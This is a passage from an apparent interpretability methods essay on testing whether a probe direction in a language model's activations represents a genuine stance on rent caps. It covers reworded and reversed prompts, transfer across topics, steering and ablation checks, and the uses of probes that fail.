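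**Paraphrases and reversed wording.** The score should survive ten rewordings of the proposal, including unattractive ones such as "Rent caps are a blunt tool, but the city should adopt them." It should reverse for "The city should leave rents uncapped." The two measures that Sadiekh and colleagues developed for harmful and safe statements work here as well:

| Outcome | "Cap rents": Agree, Disagree | "Leave rents uncapped": Agree, Disagree | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
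|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.14, 0.87 | Below 0.001 | 0.23 |
| Failure | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

In the second row, the probe accepts both proposals, so it may be responding to the answer word or to a confident tone. The problem could also be in the model, which the researcher can check by asking it directly with the same wordings. If the model's answers are stable and the probe's are not, the probe is probably at fault. If both change, the model may have no settled stance to find. If the probe passes by reversing its answer when the proposal is reversed, wording is an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still be tracking the views of tenants or left-wing voters, which would reverse in the same way.

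To check whether the direction works on new topics, the researcher trains a probe on the 540 statements that aren't about housing and tests it on the 60 that are. Passing suggests that the direction represents something more general than the vocabulary of the housing debate. If the probe fails, the model may still have an opinion, because Pradhan and colleagues found that the best direction for a model's own side can differ between subjects. But the researcher then can't use undisputed statements on other subjects to interpret a score on rents.

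The most useful topics are those on which the model openly disagrees with the political camp it usually sides with. If it takes the left-wing side on 80 of 100 statements and the right-wing side on 20, a direction for political camp will match its answers on the 80 as well as a direction for its own stance will, so only the other 20 can distinguish the two directions.

**Changing the activation.** Finally, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it answers questions about rents. Pushing towards "agree" should make its replies more favourable to rent caps, and pushing the other way should make them less so. *Don't Ask* (2026) provides a suitable scoring method, in which an outside model reads two answers steered in opposite directions and picks the one closer to a named state. Across 32 combinations of model and concept, the outside model picked the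 expected answer 63 to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. For rent caps, this method would also separately check the direction's sign.

Other directions of the same length should have much less effect. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B from one extreme to the other along a learned direction for correctness had an effect of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction had an effect of −0.8 points and a perpendicular one −0.3, neither statistically significant. Researchers also need to read the replies, because strong steering can degrade the text. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, one setting appeared to double the behaviour of interest, but 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops.

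A failed steering test is weaker evidence against the claim than one might expect, because the best direction for reading a feature is often a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction affected unrelated text equally. The best probe was never the best direction for steering, which worked better with directions closer to the difference between the two classes' average activations.

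For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, s + n and n, where s is the stance (1 or −1) and n is noise that affects both. Projecting the activation onto the direction (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and recovers the stance exactly. But the two stances differ only in the first number, so pushing the activation along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with the stance. Before abandoning the claim, the researcher should therefore try pushing along the difference between the average activations of texts that the probe classifies as "agree" and "disagree".

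Passing this test shows that the direction affects what the model writes, which none of the other tests can show. The direction may still represent agreement in general, so the researcher should check that it doesn't also make the model endorse false claims about spelling. It could also represent writing like a tenant rather than supporting rent caps. Pushing the model towards rent caps might also create a preference that wasn't there before.

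Removing the direction is a better test of a hidden opinion. Suppose the model declines to take sides on rent caps but gives slightly higher marks to essays that favour them than to equally good essays against them. If removing the direction eliminates this bias, and removing random directions does not, the model was probably using the direction in its marking. If the model shows no behaviour of this kind, it is hard to say in what sense it favours anything.

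Passing all these tests would give good support to the claim that a stable feature influences what the model writes about rents. The feature might still belong to a character that the model plays by default. Farquhar and colleagues say they would change their minds about methods like CCS if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates. Similar evidence for opinions would help rule out the possibility of a default character. Without it, the distinction between the model and the character has little practical importance as long as the character governs the model's behaviour everywhere, but it matters a great deal if another prompt can replace the character.

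### What remains useful when the claim fails

A probe that fails the audit can still show which features a set of questions brings out. If the leading direction separates pleasant proposals from unpleasant ones, the researcher learns that the questionnaire mixes pleasantness with policy and can rewrite it. If "Agree" is the left-wing answer to 500 of the 600 statements, reversing half of them will make it easier to tell political camp from a habit of agreeing. Farquhar and colleagues reject CCS as a way to discover knowledge, but they think contrast pairs may remain useful for interpreting models.

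The same method can compare prompts. If the leading direction tracks political camp when the prompt asks for an opinion and factual accuracy when it asks for a policy analysis, the two prompts evidently make different features prominent. This matters when comparing the model's answers to them, even if neither direction represents a stance.

Researchers can also use disagreements between the probe and the model's answers to decide what to test further. If the two differ on 40 of the 600 statements, the researcher can put each of those 40 to the model in ten wordings, ask it for advice that depends on them, and have it grade essays on both sides. The evidence for any opinion found this way is the model's behavior, since the probe was only used to choose which statements to test.
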